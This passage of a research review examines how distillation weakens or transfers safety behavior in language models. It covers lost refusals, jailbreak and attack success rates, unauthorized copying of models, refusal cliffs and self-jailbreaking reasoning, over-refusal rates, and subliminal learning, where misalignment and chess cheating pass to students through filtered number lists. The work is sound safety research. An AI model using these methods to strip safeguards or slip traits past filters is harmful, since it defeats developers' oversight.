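The teachers may also have been less safe than the experiment assumes. Budathoki and colleagues label them "fine-tuned" in one set of results, where the Llama teacher scores 30.44 for overlap with reference answers and the Gemma teacher 31.51, compared with 20.20 and 22.91 for the unmodified models. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the larger Gemma model with the chat template, and without any teacher, raised its ASR on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%, which shows that this kind of data can do as much damage without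 distillation. If the Gemma teacher had been trained similarly, the student was learning from a model that had lost many of its refusals, and the experiment is weaker evidence about safe teachers.

The refusal direction also changed. In students distilled with the template, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, compared with at least 0.97 after plain-text distillation. In Kadadekar's quantized models, by contrast, the direction stayed almost the same even when refusals fell sharply. Some of the change in the distilled students may have little to do with refusal, because Budathoki and colleagues took the harmless prompts for this measurement from Dolly, their training dataset.

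The new direction still had some control over refusal in the distilled Gemma and Qwen models, so they had evidently kept part of the mechanism that makes them refuse. Removing the direction from the template-trained students raised ASR on 40 harmful prompts from 25.0% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% for Qwen. For Llama the rate fell, but nine of the 40 replies had become repetitive or off-topic, which the automated judge doesn't count as compliance.

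### Training on a teacher's refusals

An obvious remedy is to include harmful prompts, so that the student can learn from the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in ten languages in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a multilingual safety dataset, to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open chat models on its replies. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's probabilities, so the students learned only from the text. On a separate test set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1%, a lower rate than any of the students had before training.

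| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and repeated runs confirmed both results. Llama's rate of unsafe replies rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, and in three further runs the rate was slightly lower than before training. In those runs its rate of safe replies also fell, from 77.3% to between 71% and 72%, because more of its output was irrelevant or incoherent.

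Model size doesn't explain Gemma's result. The rate rose from 4.8% to 11.6% in the much larger Gemma-3-12B and from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B, but by less than one point in Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA gave a rate of 19.8%, nearly as bad as with LoRA.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to borderline refusals, which they call "boundary" replies. These are safe but discuss a sensitive subject in some depth. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, for example, o1-mini mentioned motorways and efforts to reduce unemployment, then explained why these could not be separated from the regime's crimes. The distilled Gemma model answered the same question with a list of ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time. A student may learn from such examples to engage with sensitive prompts without learning the judgment that kept the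 teacher's replies safe.

Another model, Gemma-3-12B, sorted o1-mini's replies into 57.2% simple refusals, 33.1% boundary replies and 9.7% that were neither. Students trained only on the simple refusals did much better (last column of the table). Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, but Gemma's rate was still more than twice its starting level.

This result makes borderline refusals a plausible cause but doesn't rule out others. Training only on simple refusals also removed any replies in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request, because those were labeled "neither". It cut the training set by more than 40% as well, and a smaller dataset might have done less damage regardless of its content. Removing the same number of replies at random would have tested whether size made the difference.

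It is also unclear how useful the safer students are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report over-refusal, which training on nothing but refusals could easily increase. The students also became worse at school mathematics, with or without the boundary replies. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the replies and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals. Simple refusals may also survive further training less well, as stock refusals did in the earlier experiments.

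Distillation can also make a model more dangerous by making it more fluent. Qwen3-8B's rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies in Swahili and Javanese fell after training, even though the XSafety prompts include neither language. Its rate of unsafe replies in those languages rose by about the same amount.

The available evidence suggests that the students would have been less safe if they had been trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues summarize an anonymous 2025 study in which distillation on probabilities reduced safety by about 50% more than distillation on text alone.

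### A medical model trained on harmless answers

The students described so far had safety training that distillation could remove. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) instead trained a Llama-3-8B base model on answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, gave to harmless questions. They then tested the student, the teacher and the original base model on harmful medical requests and used Llama Guard to label the replies.

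| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 handwritten prompts | Unsafe replies, 5,000 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46% | 48% |
| Teacher | 66% | 49% |
| Student | 86% | 65% |

The student was less safe than both models it came from. Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill passed to the student but safety did not. However, a teacher that gives unsafe replies to half or more of harmful prompts has little safety to pass on. The teacher's measurements are also hard to reconcile, since Jahan and Sun report that it gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten prompts, yet Llama Guard marked 66% of its replies unsafe.

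The student also wasn't a close copy of the teacher. On harmless medical questions, its answers resembled the base model's more than the teacher's, and by BERTScore the untrained base model was closer to the teacher than the student was. The experiment does show that training a base model on harmless answers can make it more harmful. One likely reason is that the training taught it to answer questions, including harmful ones. Similarly, Qwen3-8B became more dangerous in Swahili and Javanese as it became more fluent in them.

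### Models copied without permission

A company can distill a competitor's model by collecting its replies without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorized distillation. Developers of the copied models argue that unauthorized distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because the copies lack the originals' safeguards.

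Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made this argument in two forms, first about what distillation does to safeguards and then about how companies use it. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described models built this way as "unlikely to retain those safeguards". In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argued that distillation lets companies build models near the frontier of capability, and that they have released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". It gave the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, as an example.

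A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) supports the accusation of copying. It names six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, and lists many of the American models they allegedly distilled. Its executive summary covers the capabilities they extracted and the methods they used. The advisory is evidence that copying took place, but not that the resulting models refuse less.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated cyberattack tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This is direct evidence of a gap between the two companies' products, but it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu.

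Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said Zhipu was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The test results don't contradict Zhipu's account of its precautions, since a company can add safeguards that turn out to be weak.

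The comparison can't show that distillation caused the weakness, because GLM-5.3 and Claude also differ in their base models, their safety training and the systems around them. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need two versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained on the copied replies. No one has published such a pair for any of the accused companies' models.

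The controlled studies support part of Anthropic's February claim. A student that trains only on a teacher's harmless answers has no direct way to learn the teacher's refusals, and it may lose some of its own. Even a student that trains on the refusals can become less safe. But these students had at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers tested them right after distillation. A company that distills a competitor's model can still do its own safety training afterward, so the strength of the finished product's safeguards also depends on how much of that training the company does and how well it works.

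Distillation can't transfer some safeguards, such as a separate program that screens requests. The program isn't part of the model's weights, and a student that imitates the model's replies doesn't acquire it. Zhipu's own screening has the same limit, because people who run GLM-5.3 from its published weights can leave it out.

A student loses just as much safety behavior when the teacher's developer has agreed to the distillation as when it hasn't, so authorized and unauthorized students need the same testing. Unauthorized copying may change who ends up with a capable model and how soon, but the size of that effect is disputed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

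## The DeepSeek-R1 students and other models trained to reason

Developers also use distillation to make reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The best-known examples are six smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside R1, its large reasoning model. Five of these six students began as base models, so they had no assistant's safety training to lose. Evaluations have compared the students with ordinary assistants and described the differences as effects of distillation, which is misleading for those five.

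### How DeepSeek made the six students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 in alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the partly trained model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 examples of written reasoning, nearly all in mathematics and code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them taken from the training data for its earlier assistant, V3.

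The six students went through all 800,000 examples two or three times during training. They learned only from the text, so α was zero in the distillation loss described earlier. They had no reinforcement learning of their own.

R1's main harmlessness training came after DeepSeek had created the 600,000 reasoning examples. In this final round of reinforcement learning, a second model scored R1's replies for safety, including the written reasoning. The students therefore learned to reason from an earlier version of R1 that hadn't had this training. The other examples may include some refusals, since they reuse V3's data, but DeepSeek doesn't list safety among their subjects.

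The finished R1 might not have been a very safe teacher either. DeepSeek rated its safety as moderate when it ran without the company's separate risk control system. The University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it fulfilled all of them.

*DeepSeek-R1* also lists the models the students started from. Only the largest student began as an assistant, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The others began as the base versof Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Comparing one of these five students with an assistant from the same family can help someone choose between the two, but it can't show that distillation removed the assistant's refusals, because the student wasn't made from that assistant.

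### The Chinese-language tests of March 2025

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecommunications company China Unicom, was an early evaluation of all six students. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could identify risky content, then asked risky questions that a model should decline. They list all six starting models as assistants, which contradicts DeepSeek's paper. In the table, each arrow runs from the assistant they tested to the student.

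| Student | Actually began as | Risks identified | Risky questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Base model | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Base model | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | Base model | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Base model | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
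| Qwen 32B | Base model | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | Assistant | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. Four of the six students identified fewer risks than the assistants, and all six did worse on discrimination, with the 7B model scoring 25.4 points lower. But four students gave fewer harmful replies, and the other two gave only slightly more.

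The last row is the only one that compares a student with its real parent. The 70B student became worse at identifying risky content, but it refused slightly more of the risky questions and gave half as many harmful replies. Its refusal rate on discriminatory questions fell from 25.9% to 19.8%. One pair of models on one Chinese test is little evidence, but it doesn't suggest that training on R1's reasoning eliminates safety behavior.

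The China Unicom team also released repaired versions of R1 and the students. They fine-tuned every weight on about 50,000 examples, which combined safety instructions with written reasoning. On average, the share of risks the models identified rose by 10.7 percentage points, the share of risky questions they refused rose by 18.4 points, and their rate of harmful replies fell by 1.5 points. Reasoning scores did not decline significantly. The team's tests weren't designed to measure over-refusal.

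### Three routes to a reasoning model

In a broader comparison from June 2026, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights against assistants of matching size. They covered six dimensions: safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgment, privacy, and the handling of questions about events after a model's training.

They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The supervised models, from the s1.1 series, learned from worked examples of reasoning. The reinforcement-learning models were trained with rewards for good answers, and the distilled models were four of the R1 students. The supervised and distilled categories overlap, since the R1 students also learned by supervised training on written reasoning. The table gives averages for each group.

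| Measure | Assistants | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic text | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped replies, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy on short ethics questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
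| Short ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of declining | 22.4% | 82.7% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Questions about later events refused | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

The supervised models did worst on most measures. The distilled models protected private data better than the assistants but were more likely to answer questions about events they couldn't know about.

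The most striking gap was on harmful requests, such as how to hide malicious code in an innocent-looking file. The safety score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, was about 80% for the assistants and about 20% for the distilled students. All four students began as base models, so the scores compare two kinds of descendant, one with an assistant's safety training and one trained on R1's reasoning, though Kini and colleagues present the difference as a fall. The gap matters to anyone who replaces an assistant with one of these students, but it is weak evidence of how much safety distillation destroys. There is no breakdown by model and no equivalent score for the other two routes.

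The s1.1 models are better evidence of a real loss, because their developers started from Qwen assistants. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the share of safe replies on three sets of harmful prompts. The average was 82.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38.3% for s1.1-7B. The share fell from 97% to 28% on one set of plainly worded requests, but only from 56.8% to 48.8% on jailbreak prompts, which the Qwen model had already handled poorly.

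The ranking of the three routes is less certain than it looks in the table. The "Assistants" column averages five assistants, but each route was tested at different sizes and so has different matching assistants. When each reasoning model is compared only with its matching assistant, toxicity under neutral instructions rises by an average of 18.0 points for the supervised models and 21.7 for the reinforcement-learning models, which reverses the order Kini and colleagues report. The average rise for the distilled models is only 0.3 points, because toxicity rose by more than 11 points in two students and fell by 5 and 17 points in the other two.

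The stereotyping result for reinforcement learning is an average of three models, and it depends almost entirely on one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which gave stereotyped replies to 43% of prompts under neutral instructions. The other two scored close to zero. DeepScaleR's developers made it by applying reinforcement learning to the smallest R1 student, which scored 39%. The assistant scored 16%, so most of the difference between it and DeepScaleR was present before the reinforcement learning.

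### Refusing harmless questions

Damage to safety behavior can also include over-refusal. The ethics test asks whether an everyday act was wrong, such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist is going to hurt him. The supervised models refused 82.73% of the short questions, while the assistants refused 0.52%.

However, some of these refusals may not reflect caution. The 82.73% is the average of three models, which refused 100%, 72.3% and 75.9% of the questions. The model that refused every question, s1.1-1.5B, refused none once the prompt included five worked examples. It had probably failed to give its verdict in the required form, rather than judging the questions dangerous. It was also less accurate than the assistant on a set of mathematics problems (42.4% compared with 49.8%), so the training seems to have damaged it more generally.

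The larger supervised models kept refusing after five examples, at even higher rates. But Xie and colleagues found no over-refusal in s1.1-7B on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. The same model refused 72.3% of the short ethics questions and 85% of factual questions about 2023, which are no more sensitive than the prompts in XSTest. The two studies may define refusal differently, or the demand for an exact answer may have caused the refusals. Either way, s1.1-7B became less useful on some harmless questions and much more willing to answer harmful ones.

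### Measuring drift with KL divergence

Kini and colleagues suggest that such changes result from a general drift away from the original assistant, which they measure with the reverse KL divergence described earlier. Here the assistant takes the teacher's place, and the measure covers whole replies written by the reasoning model instead of single tokens. The table gives the results for the 1.5B models. Its first row compares the ordinary assistant with its base model, as a reference for the size of the other values.

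| Comparison | Questions about events | Ethics questions | Toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and its base model | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and assistant | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| Distilled and assistant | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |
| Supervised and assistant | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |

The supervised model drifted furthest on every kind of prompt and also had some of the worst results, which fits the hypothesis. But the size of the drift poorly predicts the size of the damage. A drift of 19 on ethics questions accompanied a 46-point rise in refusals, while a drift of 346 on toxicity prompts accompanied a rise of only 12 points in the toxicity score. On questions about events after training, the reinforcement-learning and distilled models drifted less than the assistant had from its own base model, yet their refusal rates were less than half the assistant's.

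Length is one reason. Drift adds up over every token, so if the two models differ by an average of 0.3 per token, a reply of 50 tokens has a drift of 15 and a reply of 1,200 tokens has a drift of 360. For a model that writes reasoning z before its answer y, the total divides into two parts:

total drift = drift in z + average drift in y given z

A model could reason at length in an unfamiliar style and then give exactly the answer the assistant would have given. Its total drift would be large even though its refusals hadn't changed. Total drift also doesn't show the direction of a change, so it can't distinguish a model that refuses too little from one that refuses too much.

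The evidence covers one model per route. The distilled model is again compared with an assistant that wasn't its parent. Kini and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. A developer could treat a large drift as a reason to test a model more carefully, but a small drift wouldn't justify skipping the tests.

### The refusal cliff and self-jailbreaking

Two lines of research look for the point at which refusal fails. In the first, from October 2025, researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate at each token how strongly the model was heading toward a refusal. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this drop a "refusal cliff".

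A probe alone can't prove that a model was about to refuse, since it might be detecting only that the prompt is harmful. So the researchers also switched off a small share of the attention heads, chosen because they worked against refusal, and the models fulfilled far fewer harmful requests. This is stronger evidence that part of the refusal mechanism was still there and something else was suppressing it.

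The other account, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is that the failure occurs in the model's written reasoning. After training on harmless subjects such as mathematics, a model may write that a request is harmful and then give its own reason to comply. For example, it may write that the user is a security professional, although the prompt doesn't say so. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking because the model writes the kind of excuse an attacker would normally supply.

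In both accounts, the model still recognizes harm but then fails to refuse. Someone monitoring the written reasoning could notice an invented excuse, but might not detect a refusal cliff, because the reasoning can be sound until the harmful answer begins. Both failures could also occur in one model on different prompts.

### Whether safety was erased or only stopped being expressed

If a model still recognizes harm, it might need very little training to start refusing again. Xie and colleagues tested this by training s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs a short, fixed piece of reasoning with a refusal, STAR-1 contains longer reasoning based on safety policies, and R1-ACT has the model assess how harmful a request is before it responds. (This resembles deliberative alignment, a method covered in a later section.)

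| Training data | Examples | Safe replies to harmful prompts | XSTest prompts not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests. Xie and colleagues think the examples activated knowledge the model already had.

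The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned a new habit. The earlier experiments with fixed refusals showed that models can learn a stock refusal very quickly. The retrained models gave safe replies more often than the original assistant (82.8%), with most of the gain on jailbreak prompts. Restoring the assistant's old behavior would not explain why they were clearly safer than the assistant. They also over-refused, rejecting between 48% and 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, so they didn't teach the model when not to refuse. The full dataset includes harmless requests, and over-refusal was much lower after training on it.

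Training on larger safety datasets also lowered the model's average score on four reasoning tests, from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues reduced this loss by having s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. With the rewritten data, its reasoning scores were between 42.3% and 48.7%, and at least 96% of its replies to harmful prompts were safe.

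ThinkSafe, a method from January 2026, uses no outside examples. It steers the weakened model toward refusing harmful prompts, then trains the model on the safe reasoning it writes so that it refuses without steering. The method improved safety in R1 students and Qwen3 models while largely preserving their reasoning ability. If a model can write a sound refusal when steered, it has evidently kept the ability to recognize harm and explain why it shouldn't help.

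But most R1 students never had an assistant's safety training, so their ability must come from pretraining or the reasoning data. Easy repair is therefore weaker evidence that safety training survived, since a model that never had any may be just as easy to repair.

Training a base model on the same ten examples would help settle the question. If it learned to refuse as well as s1.1-7B did, the quick recovery would not show whether any of the assistant's safety training remained. Researchers could also compare the repaired model with the original assistant prompt by prompt. If the old behavior had survived, the two should refuse mostly the same requests, including the same borderline ones.

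## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation on harmless data can fail to pass on a teacher's refusals, but it can also pass on traits that nobody meant to transfer. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this unintended transfer in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning, because the training data seems unrelated to the trait.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

The standard experiment starts with two copies of one model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. When they ask the student to name its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

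How often a hidden trait passes from teacher to student depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change every weight, and 87% of the time when training was limited to the smallest possible LoRA correction. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, as did more data, provided the examples were new. The results for small corrections and penalties are surprising because developers use both to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that a constrained student learns a simple explanation of the data, such as a liking for cats. They report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical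 figure.

The student may pick up a subject without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), some teachers loved cats and others hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of teachers that loved cats named a cat in 42% of answers and students of teachers that hated cats did so in 39%, compared with 8% before training. But with the color crimson, students of teachers that loved it named it as their favorite 65% of the time, and students of teachers that hated it only 3%.

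More complicated behavior can pass through numbers too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name.

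### Misalignment and three kinds of distillation

Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment could pass through numbers, code and written reasoning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) compares three ways of training the student. The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a safe assistant on about 4,100 harmful replies for one task in one field, such as medical advice. One such reply was that a user who felt better could simply stop taking their antidepressants.

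The student was a fresh copy of the original assistant. It trained on 240 ordinary prompts about 29 subjects, with several replies to each. In the first method, it learned to reproduce replies the teacher had written. In the second, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token in those replies. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student wrote the replies and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student had chosen. For the first two methods, an AI judge removed unsafe or incoherent replies before training. The table gives the share of test replies that were coherent but harmful, not counting refusals.

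| Model | Teacher | Student, sampled text | Student, full probabilities | Student, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Training on sampled text transferred the least misalignment. The on-policy result is the most striking because those students never trained on the teacher's text. The student became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with the student's own rare harmful replies removed before each update, which suggests that the training hadn't simply reinforced those replies.

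Some of this transfer may not have been hidden. Many of the prompts asked for advice, and a filter can miss replies that are slightly too reckless. Filtering the text also leaves the teacher's probabilities for harmful words in place. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined this problem in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using a teacher that favored bears. When they left animal names out of the comparison between the two models' probabilities, transfer dropped sharply but didn't disappear.

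Askin and colleagues also used mathematics problems as training prompts, which leave much less room for bad advice. In this test, the Llama teachers gave harmful replies 83.3% of the time and the original assistant 6.7%. Students trained on mathematics did so 24.5% to 31.8% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 57.6% to 71.5% for students trained on the ordinary prompts. The mathematics set was more than six times as large, so its size can't explain the weaker transfer.

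### The theorem and its conditions

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small step toward a teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the reasoning. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that some training then shifts the teacher's weights by Δ_T. Let J be a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the distillation prompts. If the shift is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about

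output gap ≈ J Δ_T

One small training step to close this gap changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is a small positive number. To find out whether the student has moved toward the teacher, multiply the two shifts together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's shift was a small step that reduced some loss, such as the loss on a set of answers that express a love of owls, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

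Suppose a model has two weights, and its only output is the first weight minus the second. If the teacher's weights shift by (3, 4), its output falls by 1. To match it, the student moves in the direction (−1, 1). Its first weight goes the wrong way, but the dot product of its direction with the teacher's shift is −3 + 4 = 1, which is positive, so overall it gets closer to the teacher. Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the same output is the sum of the two weights. To lower that output by 1, the student moves in the direction (−1, −1). The dot product is then −7, so the student moves away from the teacher while imitating it.

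The proof needs a shared starting point and small changes. The teacher's shift must also affect the outputs that the student sees, or the student won't change. Zhang and Chen illustrate this last condition with small image classifiers. They taught a teacher to confuse two kinds of clothing, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, passed on almost none of the confusion.

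Real distillation takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps in a small digit classifier with three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it then read 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly toward better digit reading. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10% while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, which shows that this part caused the transfer in this classifier. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a related result for the same kind of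 setup, in which the transfer runs through the layers that both sets of outputs share. Neither experiment involves a language model.

### Teachers and students with different base models

In the original experiments, a love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The two-weight example suggests that such transfers would fail, but the theorem neither guarantees transfer between different models nor rules it out.

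In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the teacher's number lists. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the acquired behavior. The direction makes talk of cats more likely, but it also makes certain numbers more likely, and this side effect may differ between models. In a test of this idea, adding a model's own direction helped it predict number lists it had written while it had the trait, but adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

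Traits can pass weakly between different models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small base models, most of them Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted how many students came to favor the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights a model had before pretraining.

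| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
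| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The figures are increases in the probability that the next token is the animal's name, so an increase of two points would rarely be noticeable in conversation.

Transfer between model families can be stronger when the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. In their review of this work, Feng and colleagues report that these answers keep faint traces of the teacher's preference even after filtering, and that people and AI judges can often spot them. The student may just be learning from these traces, which any model could do.

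### What the numbers carry, and what a filter can remove

A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or the link between cats and numbers might be an accident of one model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, August 2026) reports a test of these two explanations. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should drown out learned associations and create new accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the link is accidental.

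This is good evidence that accidental links contribute, though Hadley and Gultepe don't claim it proves that the links are the only cause. Noise might also make a model easier to change with any kind of training. Hadley and Gultepe's other results complicate the account by Blank and colleagues, because students imitated a fixed direction only when the researchers had added one to the teacher, and not when the teacher had a system prompt.

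Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

A developer can use the model itself to look for accidental links, which can't be removed by a filter that looks for cats or anything a reader would associate with cats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset. They first replace the system prompt with a set of numbers and adjust those numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the model predicts the data well. Then they ask the model to put this prompt into words, and keep the sentences that best help it predict the data. The recovered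 prompt named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method sometimes found a trait in data that the student had learned nothing from, so it can warn of a risk before training begins.

This method works best for checking data from a known model. The number lists in these tests came from teacher models given a system prompt, and the search used the same model that wrote them. A developer who doesn't know where a dataset came from may search with the wrong model and find nothing. The method did recover traits across different models in another setting, where the researchers had selected existing preference data to favor a trait.

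### Realignment by an aligned teacher

Hidden transfer can also make a model safer. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher and the 240 ordinary prompts to retrain students they had made misaligned. All three methods brought the rate of harmful replies close to the original assistant's. The prompts weren't written for safety training, but some covered addiction, mental health and crises, so the teacher's replies could demonstrate safe behavior openly.

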